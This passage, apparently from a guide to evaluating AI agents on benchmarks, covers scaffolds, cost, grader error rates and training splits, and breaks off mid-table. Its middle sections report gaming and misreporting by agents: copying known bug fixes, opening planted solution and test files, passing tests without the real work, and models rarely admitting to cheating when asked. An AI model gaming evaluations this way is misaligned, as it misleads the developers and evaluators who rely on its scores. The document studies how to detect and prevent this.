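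A limit that is too tight for every agent may distort a ranking less than one that is too tight for only some. When the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, it reported that eight tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Buchanan and colleagues found that the repairs in version 2.1 raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left their order almost unchanged (rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order). The repairs also corrected instructions and outdated software, so resources account for only part of the rise. Since version 4.0, any change to the agent's resources has counted as a new major version of Terminal-Bench, for which every agent must run again.

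### Two fair comparisons

One fair way to compare models is to give them the same scaffold and limits, which shows which model works best through that particular interface. Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* recommends the Terminus agent to anyone who wants to test a model rather than an agent. The choice of scaffold can still favour some models. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek ranks first and Kimi last with Codex CLI, while MiniMax ranks first and Kimi second with OpenCode.

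The other approach gives each model its best scaffold, again with the same limits. This suits someone choosing a complete system, and on SWE-bench-45 it ranks the models in the order MiniMax, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen. The winning margin may reflect a better scaffold or more work adjusting it, so it can't be credited to the model alone.

Public leaderboards often mix differences between models with differences between scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI at 87.4%, Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code at 83.8%, and Fable 5 with Terminus 2 at 80.5%. The first two results allow a comparison of complete systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two allow a comparison of scaffolds on the same model. The first and third differ in both model and scaffold, so the 6.9-point gap between them can't be divided into a model effect and a scaffold effect. *Inside the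 Scaffold* (2026) raises the same objection to studies that compare the behaviour of agents built on different models.

### Why cost belongs beside the score

An agent can often raise its score by spending more, for example on checking its work or trying again. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against cost and look for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agents that no other agent or mix of agents beats on accuracy at the same cost. The most expensive run was on this frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

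τ-bench reported its costs in June 2024. With GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the customer, an average retail task cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. Input made up 95.9% of the agent's cost, mainly because of the long company rules and tool descriptions. Yao and colleagues put the price of one trial per task at around $200, but 115 tasks at $0.61 come to about $70. Three trials per task would cost about $210.

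Failed trials cost money too, so Vats and Golev divide the tokens an agent used across all trials by the number of tasks it solved. On 50 terminal tasks with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the scaffold Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, although their success rates were similar, at 48% and 50%. Part of this fortyfold gap may come from how tokens were counted, because Goose's figure works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to include the instructions and the conversation so far.

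Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices, with separate rates for new input, output and *cached* input, which the provider has already processed and usually charges less for. They found smaller cost differences between scaffolds, ranging from under 10% with some models to a factor of three or four with another.

Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper by the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote their paper. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in dollars, and in three when they counted tokens. If a report gives the token counts for each kind of input and output, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

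## How success is graded and where grading errs

When a trial ends, the grader marks it as a pass or a fail based on what the agent left behind. Every grader checks only part of the evidence, so it can pass a trial in which the agent didn't do the task (a false pass) or fail one in which it did (a false fail), even when the agent wasn't trying to exploit the grader.

The table compares the main types. A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model applies, and a model judge is a language model that reads the record of a trial and gives a verdict.

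| Grader | What it reads | What it cannot see | Example of a false pass | Example of a false fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | the submitted text or number | how the agent got it | a lucky guess | a correct number, rounded differently |
| Final-state comparison | the database or files at the end | the conversation and the order of actions | a refund made without the customer's consent | a different outcome that the rules also allow |
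| Test suite | how the result behaves in the chosen tests | behaviour that no test covers | a repair that breaks on an untested input | a working script saved in a folder the tests don't check |
| Rubric | whatever the criteria mention | anything they leave out | a reply that meets every criterion but includes an invented promise | a good solution that skips a listed step |
| Model judge | usually the transcript | records that the transcript doesn't show | a polite conversation that ends in a forbidden cancellation | a correct action that the judge thinks the rules forbid |

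### How wrong grades change a success rate

Let s be the true success rate. Let α be the false-pass rate, the share of failed trials that the grader passes, and β the false-fail rate, the share of successful trials that it fails. Then

observed rate = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α.

Suppose a grader passes 10% of failed attempts (α = 0.10) and fails 5% of successful ones (β = 0.05). An agent with a true success rate of 50% then scores 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 52.5%, and one with a true rate of 30% scores 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35.5%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 17 because the weaker agent has more failures for the grader to pass by mistake.

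The formula is equivalent to α + s(1 − α − β), so grading errors multiply every true difference by the same factor, here 0.85. With this grader, an agent that never succeeded would score 10% and a perfect one 95%.

Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

s = (observed rate − α) / (1 − α − β).

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language models as judges of agents that handle customer transactions, recommends correcting reported scores with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978.

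The correction works only if the error rates apply to the agent being measured. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. Suppose a second agent has a true rate of 45% but describes its failed work more convincingly, which raises α to 0.25 for that agent. Its measured rate would be 56.5%, and it would rank above the agent whose true rate is 50%.

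### Exact answers and test suites

Graders that compare answers can be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found several faults, including ambiguous instructions, tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After the repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed, so the 53-point rise can't all be credited to better grading.

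Looser matching can instead accept wrong answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a grader that searches for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France and would therefore accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". τ-bench's check on what the agent tells the customer has the same weakness. In the water bottle task, an agent could swap the two amounts, calling $41.64 the refund and $54.04 the saving, and still pass that check.

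Test suites miss errors that their designers didn't think to test for. In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics processors, and the grader runs them on inputs with random values but fixed shapes and memory layouts. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that had passed and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31%.

Tests can also require something that the instruction never mentions. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. In several tasks from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, the instruction was to reach a certain score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. A model could therefore fail by following the instruction exactly, or pass by ignoring the target and continuing. Anthropic suggests that two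 experts should independently reach the same verdict on a trial, and that a task is probably broken if leading models fail it in every one of many trials.

### Comparing the final state

A final-state comparison accepts any route to the right result, even a bad one such as returning Mei Davis's water bottle without her agreement. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline domain in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed records broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

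To find out how often τ²-bench's own grader is wrong, Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, for 2,160 trials. Two people then labelled 120 of these trials without seeing any grader's verdict. Im weighted the labels to represent all 2,160 trials.

The grader and the people agreed on 81.8% of trials about whether the agent had handled the request correctly. False passes made up 7.0% of all trials and false fails 11.2%. The people judged 56.8% of trials correct, which gives

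α = 0.070 / 0.432 ≈ 0.16 and β = 0.112 / 0.568 ≈ 0.20.

Putting these rates into the formula gives an observed success rate of about 53%, four points below the 57% that the people found. The grader was wrong about nearly one trial in five, but its errors mostly cancelled out in the overall rate. They might not cancel out for another agent, and cancelling doesn't help a developer who reads individual failures to find out what to fix.

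Some of the disagreement may come from the two human annotators, one of whom was Im. They agreed with each other on 84.2% of trials before discussing their differences.

A final-state grader can also check the wrong place. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, includes problems on live websites, and its grading scripts locate results by their position in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome browser section, which understated the performance of the agent they tested by 28 percentage points.

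### A permitted solution graded as a failure

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes an airline task from τ²-bench in which a customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The rules forbid changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark counts a refusal as correct. But the rules also allow any customer to change cabin, and customers in higher cabins can change flights. Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights, which the benchmark counted as a failure.

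Whether this was a false fail depends on how one reads the rules. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate in the announcement. In the system card, the technical report on the model, it describes the solution as a loophole that followed the letter of the policy but not its spirit. The model also found a second loophole, cancelling the booking and making a new one. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every route to a changed flight, the model stopped using these loopholes. The written policy had permitted something that its writers apparently wanted to prevent, and no grader could have resolved that conflict from the final database.

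False fails of this kind can hide differences between models, because they penalize only the models that find the unexpected solution. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections covered other faults too, so the loopholes may explain only part of the wider gap. Anthropic advised against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

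### Rubrics and model judges

A program can't easily check whether an agent explained a decision clearly or treated an upset customer well. To grade these qualities, benchmark designers often write a rubric and have a model apply it. But the rubric shouldn't prescribe too much. Anthropic found that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls causes good work to be marked as failed, because agents often find valid approaches the designers hadn't expected.

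Researchers usually measure how well a judge matches people with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which two raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Model judges can agree closely with human raters when given specific criteria to check. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a GPT-4.1 judge received notes listing each task's subgoals, and its majority vote over several runs agreed with a human rater at a κ of 0.84 to 0.92. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares three model judges with human labels on 200 records of coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through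 a long log.

Im's main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had no such notes and graded each trial from the transcript and the tool calls. When it judged the same trial twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it passed almost everything. Compared with the human labels, it passed about 92% of the failed trials (α) and failed about 3% of the successful ones (β). It would have reported a success rate of about 95%, while the human labels gave 57%.

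The correction formula can't give a useful estimate with a judge like this, because the divisor 1 − α − β is only about 0.04. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of more than 20 points in the estimate.

The human annotators also identified 11 trials in which the agent changed a record when it should have changed nothing. Im tested whether stronger judges, or judges that could read the company policy, would catch these cases, and compared them with a simple rule that makes no model call. The rule checks only whether the task requires some change to the records and whether any change was made.

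| Grader | Agreement with people on task success | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's own grader | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct trials as failures. Without the policy, it wrongly passed 13.1% of all trials and wrongly failed 13.2%. These errors almost cancel out, so its reported success rate would have been nearly right even though it graded about one trial in four wrongly.

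The simple rule did at least as well as any judge on task success, though its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was not statistically significant. The rule doesn't check whether a change was the right one, so it would accept a refund of the wrong amount. Someone must also specify in advance whether each task calls for a change. A company judging real conversations might not have that information, which is one reason to use a model judge.

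None of the main graders in the study could reliably judge whether the agent had followed the policy. They agreed with people on 60% to 67% of trials, while a grader that always answered "compliant" would have agreed on 69%. The two annotators also found this question hard, and their agreement was only κ = 0.31 even after they met to settle on a common criterion.

The information a judge can read matters as much as the model it uses. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where the right verdict is always known. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then inserted a single error into a copy of the run, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. This produced 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones.

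Four of the six types of error left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model acting as judge, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these errors, depending on the type. It could not detect these errors, because its input was identical to that of the correct run. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of correct runs that the judge flags from the share of their faulty copies that it flags, which gives zero for these four types.

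When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all of the errors of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed many of the invented promises that the program had inserted into the reply. There were four such promises, and the judge flagged one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model flagged 99% of all faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct run. These results come from two small models and artificial errors, so the rates may not carry over to stronger judges or to the mistakes that agents make on their own.

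Anthropic recommends using programs as graders where possible and comparing model judges closely with human experts. It also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting judges answer "Unknown" when they lack enough information, so they don't have to make something up.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on lessons about faulty tasks and graders. They began with 78 benchmarks, mostly ones that eight leading AI developers had used in model releases between January 2024 and March 2025, and classed 25 as agentic. They then drew the checks from good practice in existing benchmarks, faults others had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks.

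The checks cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. For example, in a final-state comparison, the reference should allow for every outcome a correct solution could produce. The comparison should include parts of the system the agent should leave unchanged, and a trivial or random change shouldn't pass.

The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks with open code: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The team answered most checks with yes or no, so these counts measure how common faults are but not how much they change scores. The team measured that effect separately for several benchmarks.

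An agent that gave empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. The grader scores an agent that did nothing the same as one that explained the rules and refused. Since the empty agent's true success rate is zero, its observed pass rate equals the grader's false-pass rate for this agent, α, which is 0.38 on the airline tasks. On a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader checks for text copied from the database, so an agent that recited the entire database would pass them.

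WebArena tests agents on copies of websites. Its text matching accepted answers with wrong or irrelevant additions, and its model judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults overstated performance by between 1.4% and the often-quoted 5.2%.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers hidden information from the delay. The grader checked only that the pause command appeared in the database's log, not that the database had executed it. This error overstated performance by 32.5%. The paper's headline figure, a 33% reduction in CVE-Bench's overestimate, appears to be this number rounded. A second repair, to a check that agents could pass without a real attack, lowered success rates by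 another 10%.

### Graders that nobody has compared with people

Caban argues that errors in agent benchmarks multiply. In this model, the validity of a score is at most

V₁ × V₂ × V₃,

where the three factors, each between 0 and 1, stand for the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If the factors are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the product is only 0.42.

To estimate V₃, Caban checks whether a paper reports a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance, such as κ. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 reported none, including the original papers on τ-bench, SWE-bench and OSWorld. Caban also cites a study in which a grader that searched for text agreed with human annotators at a κ of 0.049, barely better than chance. A GPT-4o mini judge reached 0.567, and two people agreed with each other at 0.835.

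This argument works for model judges but needs adjusting for deterministic graders, such as τ-bench's database comparison and SWE-bench's tests. Given the same final state, a deterministic grader always returns the same grade, so running it twice would show perfect agreement even if the grade were wrong. Caban acknowledges this and leaves V₃ blank for these benchmarks. A paper that uses only a deterministic grader has no second rater to report on, so the absence of an agreement statistic among the 26 papers is not always a fault.

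The complaint that nobody has validated these graders is still reasonable, because a perfectly consistent rule can test the wrong thing. People can check a grader by judging a sample of the same trials and comparing their verdicts with the program's. Caban recommended this in August 2026, and Im published such a comparison for τ²-bench in November. Im's figures imply agreement of roughly κ = 0.63 between the benchmark's deterministic grader and the human labels on task success, which is fairly close to the κ of 0.69 between the two annotators.

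Caban's estimates for individual benchmarks are less reliable than the general argument. Caban gives τ-bench's retail tasks a V₁ of 0.62 on the basis that an empty agent passed 38% of them, but the 38% is for the airline tasks. The empty agent passed 6% of the retail tasks, which would give a V₁ of 0.94. Caban presents the product as a heuristic rather than a proven bound. The product also counts every error as a loss, but in Im's data false passes and false fails largely offset each other, so the success rate was more accurate than the individual grades.

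## Passing a task without the intended ability

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that a project's developers have already fixed, so an agent with internet access may find the official fix and copy it. The repaired program works, so the passing grade is correct, unlike in a false pass, but it is not evidence that the agent can repair a bug itself.

Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *evaluation cheating*. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. Their definition doesn't depend on whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

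Terminal-Bench applies the word "cheating" only to the people who submit an agent. OpenBlock Labs, the company in the dispute over time limits, later submitted an agent containing encrypted solutions, and apologised. Another company's agent uploaded the test files during set-up, which the company called an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both agents from the leaderboard.

### Where shortcuts come from

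Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, sort shortcuts by the part of the benchmark that makes them possible.

| Source | What makes the shortcut possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | a published solution | the research paper on which a science question is based |
| Hidden state | readable files or settings that should be hidden | test labels stored in the agent's container |
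| Generation mechanism | a pattern in how the benchmark produces its problems | variables listed in causal order, in a task about finding causes |
| Interaction feedback | information in the grader's responses | error reports that gradually reveal the target values |
| Evaluation pipeline | a flaw in the scoring software | full marks for an empty submission |

An agent that had to summarize a book chapter read it and stopped, leaving its submission empty. The scorer gave it full marks even though the benchmark's own check had marked the submission as invalid. An agent can therefore get a misleading pass without any strategy.

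A readable answer file doesn't make a score wrong if the agent ignores it. Shao and colleagues therefore check whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An evaluator's mistake, as with the empty summary, can make a score misleading even if the agent didn't use a shortcut. A model judge, GPT-5.5, examines selected evidence from each trial and must cite the exact records that support its verdict. A program then checks that those records exist.

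On 53 science trials that people had labelled, the judge caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 independent ones. It missed more copied solutions than it wrongly flagged independent ones, so its count of copied solutions for this benchmark is probably too low.

### Why the average is misleading

The team audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. The share with a finding ranged from 0% to 67.0%, as these examples show.

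| Benchmark | Trajectories | With a finding | How the team chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | only trials that passed |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | one for each task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | already looked suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | already looked suspicious |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 7.7% | already looked suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% | no preselection reported |
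| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% | no preselection reported |

The pooled rate across all trajectories is 18%, which isn't representative of any of these benchmarks. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 findings, and without it the rate is 5%. The pooled rate therefore depends mostly on how many science trials the team happened to include.

The findings differ between benchmarks and call for different repairs. In Frontier Science, agents mostly found the source paper and copied from it. In AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, 11 of the 24 findings concern the scoring software and 8 concern hidden information that agents could read. Four of the five sets with no findings are internal test suites, whose answers are presumably not on the public web.

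The percentages still can't be used to rank benchmarks. The Frontier Science trajectories come from 960 trials, so about 34% of all trials had a finding. Some of AutoLab's findings are shortcuts that the agent never used. In one, the timing test reused the same data, so an agent could have stored the answer, but the agent wrote a real sorting program. The task is faulty, but the fault didn't inflate that agent's score.

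CAISI found much lower rates in its own older logs. Models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of trials on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Failed attempts were far more common. For example, every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench challenge, but no guess was right.

### Whether the shortcut made the difference

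An agent that copied an answer might have solved the task anyway. To measure the effect, Shao and colleagues subtract the score on the same task without the shortcut from the score with it:

G = S_exploit − S_intended.

Only five cases had a usable comparison, and in these G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the five came from another team's benchmark. These cases show how large the effect can be, but they can't be used to estimate its usual size.

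Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a larger comparison by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor audited 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Pro trajectories and found that in 63% of the successful ones, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history. When Cursor removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

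If the agent had failed every task where it had retrieved the fix, its score would have fallen by about 55 points. It fell by only 14, so the agent could apparently have solved most of these tasks itself. The share of successes that involve a shortcut can therefore greatly overstate how much the shortcut raised the score.

The restrictions also changed the ranking of models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 led the older Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access but trailed it by 4.5 points under the restrictions, which barely lowered Opus 4.6's score.

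Blocking the internet removes manuals and packages as well as answers, which makes the cause of a lower score hard to isolate. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) used a more controlled design that gave agents the same questions under three conditions. In CLEAN, the agent had only the information it was meant to have. In GOLD, one source also contained a sentence with the correct answer. In SHAM, that sentence contained a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. If agents did better in GOLD merely because they had an extra sentence to read, SHAM should have helped them too.

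| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The correct answer raised the models' success by 11 to 18 points over CLEAN, and the wrong answer lowered it by 7 to 8 points. The last column combines these two effects.

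The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 5.0 points in CLEAN but trailed it by 0.6 points in GOLD, a difference well within the margin of error. An available answer can therefore hide a real difference between models.

Luo and Peng also tested a detector that searched for a single source containing both the question's words and the agent's answer. It worked well until they split the answer across two sources, neither of which was enough alone. Agents' success rate was still 12 to 15 points higher with the correct information than with the wrong information, but the detector did worse than chance. The experiment used small, older models and encyclopedia questions, so these effects may differ in size for current agents doing longer tasks.

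### Planting shortcuts to count their use

Audits like these depend on a judge recognizing a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced a different method, planting the shortcuts in advance, and applied it to text games. Each shortcut has a function h(o, a) that equals 1 if taking action a after observation o triggers the shortcut, and 0 otherwise, so a program can count every use.

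In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A script copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder that the agent could open, as if someone had left them there by accident. Monitoring software recorded every time something read or changed these files, and the grader collected the records after the trial. The team ran five agents once on each task under five different instructions. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent opened at least one planted file.

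| Model | No instruction | General warning against hacking | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

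Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, since designers can't name a leak they don't know about. The warning roughly halved the rate for four agents but didn't reduce it for Gemini. Under this warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, but half of the first openings came in the first quarter of the trial, so many agents evidently didn't wait until they were stuck.

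The rates may undercount reward hacking because the monitoring detects only shortcuts that the team planted. But opening a file doesn't prove that the agent used or needed it. The cases in the first column are also hard to call misconduct. The paper describes a note in the folder as telling agents not to explore it, but the note as printed in the paper only explains what the files are for. In one of these trials, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

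The rates also do not measure a general tendency to cheat. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but it cheated least of the four on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the task's specification.

### Defences and their costs

Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the tests in separate containers. When a trial ends, the harness copies the agent's finished files, stores them and loads them into the grading container. The agent can't read or alter the tests because they are never in its container. Because the files are stored, the organisers can also correct a faulty test and regrade old trials without rerunning the agents. However, the designers must specify in advance which files make up the result.

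Separate containers don't help if the answer is online or the tests are weak. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to look for ways around the tests in 1,860 terminal tasks and confirmed that 331 had one. The most common workaround was a program that passed every test without doing the real work. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) argues that designers must close such gaps even if current models don't exploit them. Bercovich is more sceptical about restricting what agents may do on the machine, because agents then waste time on permissions, which makes a task harder in an uninteresting way.

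Written rules are easy to add, but they can forbid too much. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes an old rule that banned looking up any further information about a software vulnerability. The new rule lets agents download and inspect the program's source code, as human researchers would, but still bans looking up other information about the vulnerability, such as detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. CAISI also recommends enforcing such rules, because a model can otherwise score higher by ignoring them.

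Enforcement usually means reading trajectories, which takes people too long to do for every trial. CAISI has several models review each trajectory and gives them the intended solution, which makes them better at spotting unintended ones. In a test by Bercovich and colleagues, a model judge set to flag 5% of honest trials caught 82% of the shortcuts when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just the actions and their results. DebugML describes a tool that compares many trajectories to find patterns that don't show up in any single trial.

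Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for reading its transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results, which slows its work.

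Evaluators who detect cheating must decide how to score those attempts. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, while leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

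### When looking something up is a skill

Evaluators disagree most about internet access. Terminal-Bench allows it so that agents have their usual tools, but version 2.0 gives no credit for solutions found online. CAISI has moved its coding tests fully offline, while its hacking tests allow package installation and access to approved sites. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a compromise that hides the project's history and blocks GitHub, where most of the fixes are, but warns that these measures may be incomplete.

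CAISI treats information as contamination if it would not be available in the real situation that the task imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can read manuals and install packages but can't copy a fix that hasn't been written yet. Similarly, in a code-breaking challenge, CAISI accepts an agent's use of a public database of factored numbers but not of a walkthrough of the challenge.

This criterion doesn't settle every case. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a program that fights other programs in a simulated computer. The grader ran 100 rounds against each opponent and let the program keep some memory between rounds. The agent's program tried two strategies in the early rounds and then kept the one that had won more often. Shao and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the task was meant to test the design of one strong fighter. But adapting to an opponent is also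 a skill, and it would be the right approach if the stated goal were to win as many of the 100 rounds as possible.

The same action can be valid in one benchmark and invalidate the result in another. An employer who wants a bug fixed should be pleased if the agent finds that someone has already fixed it, but that success doesn't show how the agent would handle a bug nobody has solved. Jain prefers tasks from private code, where agents can use the internet as they would at work without finding the answer, but outsiders then can't inspect the tasks.

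## Training, development and test splits

If developers keep adjusting an agent until it does well on a benchmark, it may become good at those tasks and not much else. Machine-learning researchers therefore divide tasks into three sets. The agent learns from the *training set*, and its developers use the *development set* to choose between versions. They run only the final version on the *test set* and report its score.

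Without a separate test set, the score is usually too high even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a scaffold on 36 development tasks, and every version has a 60% chance of solving each task. The best of the 20 will typically score about 75% through luck, then drop to around 60% on new tasks. A test set has the same problem once developers use its scores to choose between versions.

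### Why agent tasks are hard to separate

Exam questions are fairly easy to split because each one contains its own facts, but agent tasks often share much more. τ-bench's retail tasks all use the same database, tools and domain policy, so an agent that trains on some of them has already practised the rules that the others test. Command-line tasks may share a container image, and tasks of any kind may come from the same template.

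In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) reports that AppWorld's 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios. Each scenario has three similar tasks for different simulated users. AppWorld keeps all three in the same split, whereas a random split would often put one in the training set and another in the test set. *ExpHarness* (2026) reports, for example, that the normal test set has 168 tasks from 56 scenarios.

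Benchmarks with different names can share tasks. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are both drawn from the same collection of software bugs, and 93 of the 500 Verified tasks are also in Lite. A team that trained on Lite and tested on all of Verified could therefore be testing on its own training tasks. *EnvHarness* (2026) trained on 100 Lite tasks and avoided this problem by testing only on the 407 Verified tasks that aren't in Lite.

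### Near-duplicates in τ²-bench

The telecom tasks in τ²-bench come from a generator that combines small faults, so many tasks are almost the same. In a simplified version, five faults can occur in any combination, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 tasks. Suppose a random split puts 24 tasks in the training set and 7 in the test set, and one test task combines airplane mode, switched-off mobile data and disabled roaming. Three other tasks leave out one of its faults and two add another, so five tasks differ from it by a single fault. The chance that none of these five is in the training set is about 1 in 24,000.

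The agent could then pass by repeating a repair it had practised, with one step added or removed. A search for identical tasks would not detect this, because no task is in both sets.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is used to claim. A high score would be good evidence that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar faults, but not that it can diagnose an unfamiliar one. To test that, the designers could put all 16 tasks with disabled roaming in the test set. To test whether the agent can manage longer repairs, they could train it on the 15 tasks with one or two faults and test it on the 16 with three or more.

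Barres and colleagues selected 114 of the 2,285 tasks for the benchmark, and these contain fewer near-duplicates than the full set. But each task combines several faults, so if the 114 tasks were split at random, most faults in the test set would still appear in the training set.

### Three strengths of split

A stronger split permits a broader claim. The table uses an agent that has trained on one shop's retail tasks.

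| What is new in the test set | Example | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | new requests from the same shop's customers | the agent can serve this shop |
| Environments | another shop, with its own database, tools and rules | the agent can learn to serve an unfamiliar shop |
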